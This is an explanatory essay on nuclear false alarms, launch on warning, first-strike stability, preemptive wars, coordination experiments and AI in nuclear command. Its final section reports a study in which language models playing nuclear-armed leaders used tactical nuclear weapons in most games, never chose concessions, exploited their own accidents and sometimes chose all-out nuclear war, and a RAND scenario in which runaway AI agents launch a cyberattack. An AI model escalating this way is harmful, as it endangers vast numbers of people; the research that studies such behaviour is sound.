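On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to a later release by the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared at other command posts. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president wasn't aboard. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had got into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but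 NORAD's commander later said his staff couldn't reproduce the exact failure.

NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to the radar stations, which reported no missiles, and to the fairly low tension between the superpowers.

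A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious false alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC sent bomber crews to start their engines, according to a declassified timeline from the National Security Archive. Twelve minutes after the first false display, 200 missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screens too.

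Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers differed between command posts and did not resemble a plausible attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

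During one of these alarms, a military assistant woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while the Arms Control Association places it in June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced.

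On 26 September 1983, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors within minutes that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

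On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising near Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", which connects the president to his commanders. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russian commanders ever took it for an attack.

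Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that false alerts would probably happen again but that human safeguards would contain them. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations had been worse. In the sensor example, the same alarm means a 1% chance of attack in calm times and a 50% chance in tense ones, which supports his argument.

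Petrov correctly judged his alarm to be false even at a tense time, but his reasoning depended on the small number of missiles it showed. By the same reasoning, the simulated attack of 1979 would have seemed real, because its designers had meant it to look like a real attack.

Precautions can also alarm the other side. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert, start their own and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the 1979 incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

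Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers might miss a real attack. Some confusion had followed the discovery that the June data were wrong, and they asked whether the same officers could have recognised an attack that came after stray signals. An enemy might even produce false alarms on purpose, to teach the crews to ignore them.

### The case for and against launch on warning

Launch on warning can deter an attack on missiles that would not survive it. An attacker that expects to hit empty silos gains little from surprise, so its F is lower. The defender also doesn't have to pay for stronger silos or more submarines. Schelling accepted that a force able to react within fifteen minutes could be a potent deterrent.

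A president who has the option doesn't have to use it. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defence analyst Peter Huessy uses the findings of Senators Hart and Goldwater to dispute the claim that American land-based missiles are on a "hair trigger". The senators pointed out that after a bomber's engines are started, many more steps, all controlled by senior leaders, must follow before it is sent to attack.

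But small risks add up over decades. The sensor in the example would produce about 18 false alarms in 50 years. If officers had a 99% chance of catching each one, their chance of missing at least one would still be about 17%. If two rivals both relied on such a system, the chance that at least one of them would miss a false alarm would be about 31%. A bomber that takes off by mistake can turn back, but American and Russian long-range missiles can't be recalled after launch.

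Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching under attack. Earlier safeguards had required confirmation that an attack was under way or had already happened.

The deterrent effect also depends on how a leader would behave in those few minutes. Schelling noted that whoever had to decide might be "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as quickly as a computer. A rival that expects hesitation may not be deterred. If it expects a quick launch instead, it has to count every possible false alarm as a chance of being attacked, which gives it a reason to strike first. Mutual fear can then spread as described earlier.

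### Forces that can wait

The alternative is to build second-strike forces, which remove most of the need for haste. In a 1959 essay, Albert Wohlstetter argued that having nuclear bombs did not guarantee the ability to retaliate. The weapons had to survive an attack, leaders had to decide what to do and get the order through, and the bombers or missiles had to get past the enemy's defences to reach their targets. A failure at any stage could make even a large arsenal useless as a deterrent.

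When *a* is 6, sheltering both sides' forces raises the striking threshold from 25% to about 67%, as shown earlier, because the victim of a surprise attack loses less. If submarines also cut an attacker's payoff from 8 to 0 by making retaliation certain, the threshold would rise to about 91%, and both sides could wait for a second sensor to confirm an alarm. If being struck first were no worse than fighting from the start, even a perfectly reliable alarm would not make it worth striking first.

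The benefit is partly psychological. Schelling expected that if the Soviet Union knew American forces could wait, it would be less afraid of a hasty American attack and so less hasty itself. He distinguished between a system prone to accidents and one prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more crashes than keeping them on the ground, but it would reduce the pressure to act on an ambiguous warning. For the same reason, he warned that disarmament could make war more likely if it left each side with a few weapons that it had to use quickly.

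Some weapons that strengthen deterrence also increase the incentive to preempt, as in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model. Missiles accurate enough to destroy silos do both, while a hidden force aimed at cities mainly deters. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) therefore treats stability as a stricter test than deterrence, one that requires that neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis.

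Missile defences can help or harm on the same principle. Defences around silos help their owner to wait. A shield over a whole country might also let its owner strike first and then stop the victim's few remaining missiles, which would raise the owner's F and frighten its rival. The "Golden Dome" that President Trump announced in January 2025 is meant to protect the whole United States. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists it among the signs that nuclear powers are investing more in deterrence than in cooperation.

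Nuclear forces that can survive an attack may make conventional war more common. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because leaders who fear that any fight could turn nuclear avoid fighting at all. A government that builds submarines to prevent an accidental nuclear war could also remove that fear, and may then have to spend more on deterring conventional wars.

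Even with secure forces, two sides may find it hard to stand down after a false alarm. While both are on high alert, neither can easily surprise the other, but whichever relaxes first becomes an easier target. Schelling suggested that they prepare a joint timetable in advance and have observers ready for each side to invite in, so that each could confirm the other was keeping to it. In an emergency, governments might accept inspections that they would refuse at other times.

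### When a leader can back down

A first-strike advantage does not always make war likely, even when forces are vulnerable. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games in which striking first is better than striking second, but nobody ever strikes. Striking first would still bring terrible retaliation, so a leader does it only if war seems nearly unavoidable. If the leader can end the crisis by giving way, that is usually better than striking.

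Suppose a country loses 40 if it strikes first, 60 if it is struck first, and 5 if it backs down and the crisis ends. Backing down is then better than striking first as long as the chance of being attacked anyway is below about 64%.

According to Powell's *Stability and the lack of control* (2009), a crisis between two powers is completely stable if a first strike makes sense only when the chance of war is above one half. With three powers the threshold is two thirds, and with M powers it is (M − 1)/M.

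The figure for two powers follows from the fact that, if war is certain and only one side can start it, the two sides' chances of starting it add up to 100%. At least one side must therefore see no more than a 50% chance that the other will strike first. If that side needs a higher chance to justify striking, it won't strike, and its rival has nothing to preempt. In the example, the 64% threshold guarantees peace between two powers but is slightly too low to guarantee it among three. Perry World House describes today's world as having three nuclear "peers", the United States, Russia and China.

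This reasoning requires the powers to move one after the other. In the basic game they can strike at the same time, and mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Backing down also helps only while the crisis can still be ended. A leader who believes that missiles are already on the way will not expect backing down to stop them, so false alarms and short warning times remain dangerous even where Powell's conditions hold for the crisis itself.

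### Automation and human control in 2026

American early warning is already partly automatic. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that, as the United States modernises its nuclear command systems, AI could improve how they process and verify warnings and present them to decision-makers. If AI delivered a second sensor's result a few minutes sooner, a leader might be able to lower their estimate of the chance of attack from 50% to 1% before having to decide.

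AI could also undo the benefit of having two sensors. If one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could produce false alarms from both. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train such a model partly on simulations, and the 1979 false alarm occurred when a simulation appeared on the warning screens. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

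In the 1980s the Soviet Union went beyond automatic warning and developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an American strike had killed the country's leaders. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear explosions had occurred, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Such a system might make leaders more willing to wait, since retaliation would no longer depend on their survival. It also left the decision to retaliate to those few officers and a set of automatic conditions, which troubled Blair when he learned of it.

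A government could also automate a threat to make it more believable. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) recounts a thought experiment by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically on any vessel that crosses the line. The Soviet Union would then be responsible for starting a fight. But the United States would struggle to prove that the ships would fire automatically, and a malfunction could start the fight anyway.

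Governments broadly agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have made few binding commitments. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle in November 2024. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control of nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. India, which has nuclear weapons, told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide, News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*.

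American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed human control before their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The leaders' declaration repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls this language modest and non-committal. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine of those states had boycotted the conference.

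A promise of human control means little if the person in charge has three minutes to decide and only a computer's assessment to go on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. After June 1980, for example, SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD also installed a display that showed its staff what they were sending to others.

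Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Simpler measures could also prevent false alarms. The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before missile launches, and that China set up a round-the-clock crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow. China already has a notification agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily warned the United States before its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. The centres would need a reliable way to pass each notice to radar crews, because Russia had no such system in 1995.

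## What wars, exercises and experiments show

Preemptive attacks have been rarer than we would expect if mutual fear started wars as easily as the models allow. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three cases of preemption: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

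### Why so few wars are preemptive

Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it began mainly because the attacker expected an attack on itself in the near future. This excludes surprise attacks made out of greed and what *Striking First* calls "operational preemption", which means hitting enemy forces before they can act in a war that has already begun. Counts that include preventive wars, which are fought over what a rival may be able to do years later, are much higher, at 19% to 33% of major interstate wars since Napoleon's time, depending on the criteria. Preventive wars seem to be fairly common and preemptive wars very rare.

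Part of the explanation is that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, according to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*. In Fearon's model, some peaceful deal remains possible unless they do. Reiter put more weight on politics, because a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies it needs. *Striking First* adds that this cost is highest when the threat does not look dire to outsiders. A government acting on a 30% suspicion will usually be in that position, since its allies have seen even less of the evidence.

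Three in 67 is a share of wars, however, and the theory makes predictions about crises. If only ten crises since 1816 involved a very large first-strike advantage, three preemptive wars would mean that such crises are extremely dangerous. If there were 300, the risk would be 1% per crisis. Nobody has a good count, partly because the crises that matter most can leave little trace. A government that considered striking and decided against it has no reason to publicize that, and a government that saw the danger early may have avoided the crisis altogether. The rarity of preemptive wars is therefore consistent with either a weak effect or a strong one that leaders have learned to avoid.

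Reiter also found other motives in all three of his cases. The Korean case is especially hard to classify because China's motives are still disputed. The 1914 and 1967 cases are clearer, and scholars have argued over both in detail.

### The mobilisations of 1914

In 1914 each of the continental powers planned to call up its reservists and send them to the frontier by rail faster than its enemies could. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that these plans took the decision out of the statesmen's hands. Germany's plan was the tightest. Its army had to beat France before Russia was ready, which meant marching through Belgium and seizing Liège within days of mobilising, so for Germany mobilisation practically meant war. On 1 August, after a misleading report that France might stay neutral, the Kaiser asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east instead.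 Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. (The head of the army's railway section later wrote a book to prove that he could have done it.)

Stephen Van Evera generalised the argument in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984). He argued that generals everywhere overrated the advantage of attacking, and therefore the value of a lead of a day or two. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government on 31 July that France would lose at least 15 kilometres of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. If both sides believe something like this, a rumour that one is mobilising gives the other a reason to mobilise too.

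Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that the politicians understood what mobilisation meant and kept control of it. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a message from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day after his foreign minister persuaded him that war was unavoidable. On this account, the Russians first concluded that war was coming and then hurried to prepare for it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, held his generals back until he heard that Russia had mobilised, because he wanted Russia to take the blame. France kept its troops ten kilometres from the border, largely to win over Britain.

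These delays are evidence that fear of losing a few hours did not drive everyone. Two governments gave up time or ground to look innocent, so their civilian leaders evidently thought going first would do more political harm than military good.

The striking threshold helps show which parts of Van Evera's case hold. A government that puts the chance of war at 95% should move first whether *a* is 2 or 7.6, because 95% is above the threshold in both cases. The first-strike advantage then affects when the war starts, but it doesn't explain how the estimate reached 95%. Trachtenberg's political explanation of that is more convincing: Austria meant to crush Serbia, Russia meant to prevent it, and Germany backed Austria. But exaggerated faith in the attack also left diplomats less time and made the growth of the Russian army more frightening to Germany. That fear was a motive for preventive rather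 than preemptive war, so the First World War is a doubtful fit for Reiter's list of three preemptive wars.

### Israel's attack in 1967

In mid-May 1967, Egypt moved troops into Sinai and told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave. On 22 May, President Gamal Abdel Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel called up its reserves but couldn't keep them under arms for long without crippling its economy, and it attacked on 5 June.

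Israel gained a large military advantage by striking first. Its air force sent nearly all its aircraft against Egypt's airfields, keeping back about a dozen to defend the country. On the first day it destroyed some 300 Egyptian planes, most of them on the ground, and lost about 19 of its own. The plan would have been much riskier if Egyptian planes had already been on their way to Israel.

More than 2,500 Israelis died in the 1973 war, when Israel chose not to strike first, compared with fewer than 1,000 in 1967, when it struck first. The difference is a poor measure of W − S because in 1973 most Israeli reserves were still at home when the attack came, and Egypt and Syria had much better air defences than in 1967.

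The evidence is weaker that Israel attacked because it expected to be attacked. According to the historian Michael Oren, Egypt had prepared an offensive for 27 May, which Nasser called off. But President Lyndon Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister on 26 May that American intelligence agencies saw no sign of an imminent attack and expected Israel to win easily if one came. At the end of May, the Israeli cabinet split evenly on whether to go to war, and it waited another week. Menachem Begin, who joined the government during the crisis, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai had not proved that Nasser was about to attack.

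Israeli generals had broader reasons to attack soon. They thought that Egypt was digging in, that Jordan's alliance with Egypt on 30 May had opened another front, and that each week of delay would make the eventual war bloodier. They also wanted to reopen the straits and restore Israel's power to deter its neighbours. In the payoff table, the risk of waiting had risen and P had fallen, because continued peace now meant closed straits and an army that Israel could not afford to keep mobilised. So even the standard example of preemption involved a good deal of prevention and coercion.

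By some accounts, Nasser told his commanders on 2 June that Israel would attack within days, and decided to let it strike first to avoid bringing in the United States. His officers apparently expected to lose about a fifth of the air force. If so, Egypt made the ruinous choice to wait because it had badly underestimated its own W − S. A large first-strike advantage won't frighten a side into attacking if that side doesn't know about it, though it may tempt the other side to attack.

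### Whether people choose the risk-dominant action

The historical record seldom shows what the payoffs were, but an experimenter can set them. In a laboratory stag hunt, two people each press one of two neutrally labelled keys and earn money according to both choices. The payoffs for one key match those of waiting, and the payoffs for the other match those of striking.

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) compared three such games, with 64 people in each. They chose the payoffs so that the striking threshold was 0.2 every time, and had groups of eight play 75 rounds with changing partners. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, later reanalysed these choices together with those from seven other experiments. (The last row below also includes 64 people who played an equivalent game in one of the others.)

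| P | F | W | S | p* | Waiting, round 1 | Waiting, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0.2 | 53% | 31% |
| 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 70% | 55% |
| 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 0.2 | 75% | 71% |

Striking is risk-dominant in all three games, and by the same margin when measured by the threshold. Yet most players waited at first, and in two of the games most were still waiting after eight rounds. The games differed in how much a player would lose by making a mistake. A player who is certain the other will strike loses 40 by waiting in the first game and only 12 in the third. Battalio and his colleagues found that when mistakes led to larger losses, groups settled faster and were more likely to settle on the safe, low-paying equilibrium.

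The three games also differ in how much the payoff from striking varies. It is either 35 or 40 in the first game, which is close to a sure thing, but ranges from 12 to 42 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* held this relative riskiness constant while increasing the payoff lost by a mistake, and found no effect on how often people made each choice. Making the safe action relatively less risky, with the loss from a mistake unchanged, sharply increased its use. If that is right, people respond to how safe the safe action looks, which the threshold does not fully capture.

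Dal Bó and colleagues then ran a broader experiment of their own. In the main version, 70 students at Brown University played sixteen stag hunts at once in each of fifteen rounds and never met the same partner twice. P was always 90 and W always 60, while F and S varied. The table shows seven of the sixteen games.

| F | S | p* | Safer choice | Waiting, round 1 | Waiting, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
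| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | Striking | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | Striking | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | Striking | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | Waiting | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.56 | Waiting | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | Waiting | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | Waiting | 84% | 97% |

In the last round, a majority made the risk-dominant choice in fourteen of the sixteen games, and one of the other two was a tie. That is a good record for such a simple rule, and much better than that of payoff dominance, which predicts waiting in all sixteen.

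Dal Bó and colleagues nevertheless call risk dominance neither necessary nor sufficient for people to cooperate, and the variation between groups supports this. In a game where F was 25, S was 10 and waiting was barely the safer choice, more than 90% of one group ended up waiting, compared with fewer than 20% of another. In the older experiments, when striking was risk-dominant, the share of a group waiting by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 100%. The early choices of a few people can evidently change what a whole group ends up doing.

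Whether people wait also depends on what other games they play. When other students played only the game with F at 65 and S at 20, many more waited, and the share rose with experience instead of falling to 20%. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that sixteen games at once were too much to think about, but adding actions to the single game made no difference. In Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), people who played a series of similar stag hunts moved towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever a convention emerged. Two rivals with a record of settling smaller disputes might therefore do better in their next crisis than one would expect from its payoffs.

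In the sixteen-game experiment, raising the threshold did little to increase waiting while striking remained risk-dominant, but each further rise had a large effect once waiting became risk-dominant. If governments behaved in the same way, a reform that raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 would increase waiting much less than one that raised it from 0.5 to 0.8. In the older experiments, with one game at a time, waiting rose more gradually with the threshold.

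The first round is probably the better guide to how governments would behave, because the students had fifteen rounds in which to learn, while a leader facing a disarming strike may get only one. The students were more trusting in that round, when an average of 61% waited, compared with 51% in the last. A payment method designed to remove the influence of attitudes to risk made no real difference to their choices, which suggests that doubt about the other person mattered more than dislike of gambling. But these were strangers playing for about $35, and a bad round cost them a few dollars, so experiments of this kind can't show whether the same holds when a mistake could destroy a city.

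### Private information in the laboratory

The sharper prediction of the global-games argument is that a little private uncertainty will destroy a peace that common knowledge could sustain. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had groups of 15 people choose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough of the others also chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the same figure for what the risky choice would pay if it succeeded, and in others each person saw a slightly different estimate.

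People behaved only slightly differently with common information than with private estimates. With common information, they took the risky option more often than the global-game solution predicts, which moved them towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Their choices were closer to the global-game solution when they had private estimates. Behaviour was no harder to predict with common information, even though the theory allows several equilibria in that case. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, behaviour shifted in the predicted direction.

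That fits poorly with the long chain of "they think that we think" reasoning, which ought to make private information far more destructive than public information. It fits better with Morris and Shin's shortcut of assuming even odds. On this evidence, the theory is a better guide to which changes in payoffs make peace harder than to the exact point at which peace fails. The players were also choosing between payments, with many partners at once, so the experiment is weak evidence about two governments reading intelligence reports on each other.

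### Attacking only out of fear

In a stag hunt played on a computer, the safe choice protects the player without feeling like an attack. Nobuhiro Mifune, Dora Simunovic and Toshio Yamagishi (2013) built a game in which the safe choice does feel like an attack. Two people start with equal sums, and each has a button. Whoever presses first pays a small amount, makes the other lose a much larger amount and disables the other's button. If neither presses before time runs out, both keep all their money.

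Pressing the button always costs money, so greed is not a reason to press it. Spite could be, so the experimenters compared this game with a version in which only one person had a button and therefore had no need to attack in self-defence. People attacked more when the other person also had a button. This comparison isolates the effect of fear more cleanly than any historical case could.

Even a small fear of attack should be enough to make someone attack first. Suppose each person starts with 15, the attacker pays 1 and the victim loses 10. Then P is 15, F is 14 and S is 5. If both go for the button, each has an even chance of being first, so W is 9.5. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 0.18. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance that a stranger will press should therefore try to press first, even though neither can gain money by doing so.

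Klaus Abbink and Marieke de Haan's *Trust on the Brink of Armageddon* (2014) uses the same idea of a strike that gains the attacker nothing except safety from the other player. Robert Böhm, Hannes Rusch and Özgür Gürerk (2016) studied the problem in groups. Their subjects could spend money to harm another group, and were more willing to do so when that group could harm theirs. Groups matter because a government's decision to strike is also a group decision, and because people may attack on behalf of others even if they would not do so for themselves.

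Nir Halevy (2017) asked whether people strike first because they feel afraid or only because they calculate the risk. In two of his five studies he varied the risk of attack, and more people struck first when it was higher. But putting people in a fearful mood had no consistent effect. Asking them to remember a time when they had felt hope reduced attacks, compared with asking them to remember fear or happiness. These results agree with the payoff table in that the probability of attack matters even to people who are not especially frightened. They also suggest that people facing the same odds can make different decisions depending on how they feel about the future.

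These experiments show that some people will harm a stranger who has done nothing, only because the stranger might harm them first. Their attack rates should not be applied to governments, because the players could not talk, inspect, apologise or ask anyone for advice. They also faced no outsiders who would punish an aggressor, which Reiter thought was the main restraint in practice.

### Officials facing a rival's breakthrough

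Simulated crises offer less of this control, but their players know how governments work. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, people with relevant careers play the senior officials who advise the American president. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year. Each run lasts two hours and has two turns, usually with 10 to 16 players. A facilitator acts as national security adviser, and note-takers record the discussion.

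*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a race. In the first turn, the players learn from American intelligence that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

Over six runs, the players kept returning to whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who believed it would were more willing to support aggressive measures, even if these might weaken stability between the United States and China or required the government to skip its normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. All of the players wanted the government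 to be able to judge quickly whether a claimed breakthrough was real.

This is what we would expect if the perceived size of *a* drives behaviour, and the players were chosen for their experience. But the evidence is limited because the players were not assigned their beliefs about first-mover advantage, so hawkish people may have been more inclined to believe in one. There were also fewer than a hundred players in all, if each run had the usual number. No team played China, so the players recommended measures to an imaginary president without having to see how China responded. The exercise can therefore show how a belief in first-mover advantage enters American deliberations, but not whether two such governments would drive each other into a strike.

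A second scenario tests how officials deal with an attack from an unknown source. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes four runs that began with a massive cyberattack on the United States. The players learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the story, that runaway AI agents had caused it. Until then, their advice depended on whom they suspected, and the responses they favoured for China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible. Officials who guessed wrong in the first week could have retaliated against a country that had done nothing.

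RAND presents the series as a way to prepare for crises, and Girven says its goal is not prediction. The designers chose two-hour sessions with no homework so that many different people could take part. This format is sensible for finding gaps in a government's plans, but it gave the players little time to change their minds, whereas a real crisis over a rival's AI programme would probably last for weeks.

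### Language models in nuclear crises

Adding an opponent to an exercise is easier if a machine plays the role. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise set in the summer of 2027. Members of two US House committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

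In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, replaced human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear-armed rivals in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose their actions simultaneously, and an action could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange.

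At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident or a disobeyed order. GPT-5.2 had already chosen very high rungs on the escalation ladder, a final nuclear warning in one game and a broad campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

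One of the scenarios, First Strike Fear, is close to the burglar's problem. Its outcome depended heavily on which models were playing. Against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and it reduced its level of force. But when GPT-5.2 tried nuclear signalling to show resolve without provoking Claude, Claude escalated at once. Being able to describe the spiral of fear therefore did not reliably keep Claude out of it. In the game between Gemini and GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn.

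Deadlines had the clearest effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 usually went no further than nuclear posturing and lost every game against the other models. In games with one, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won three-quarters of the time. Claude won every open-ended game against other models but a third of those with deadlines. This fits the theory of repeated games, since a threat to punish someone in later rounds can't deter them in the last one. Payne warns, though, that the deadlines came with particular stories, such as one about regime survival, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

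Accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's matches, and only the side that suffered one knew it was accidental. Models sometimes chose to exploit their own accident, reasoning that the other side would now think them reckless. Real officers had better protection in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could check a second system, while the models could check only the other side's record.

In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender. The mildest choice was to return to the starting position. Crises in Powell's games were stable mainly because players could back down, and players who never do so lose that source of stability. Nuclear threats did not induce restraint either, since opponents lowered their level of force after only a quarter of nuclear actions.

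The rules of the simulation explain some of this. Every game had a winner, either by knockout or on points at the end, and no result counted as a shared success. That removes the payoff P that the stag hunt depends on. A player in such a game has no reason to prefer peace to victory, so its aggression doesn't show what it would do if both sides gained most by waiting. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, including a taste for risk on one side, and in some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might never come again. Claude quoted that warning when it explained why it had to press its advantage. The 21 games were spread over seven scenarios and six pairings, so many of the findings rest on one or two games.

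Payne argues that models can play thousands of crises that no one could stage with people, which would make them useful for testing theories if researchers knew where the models do and don't reason like human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whom he cites, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and small changes in the description of the scenario had a large effect on their choices.
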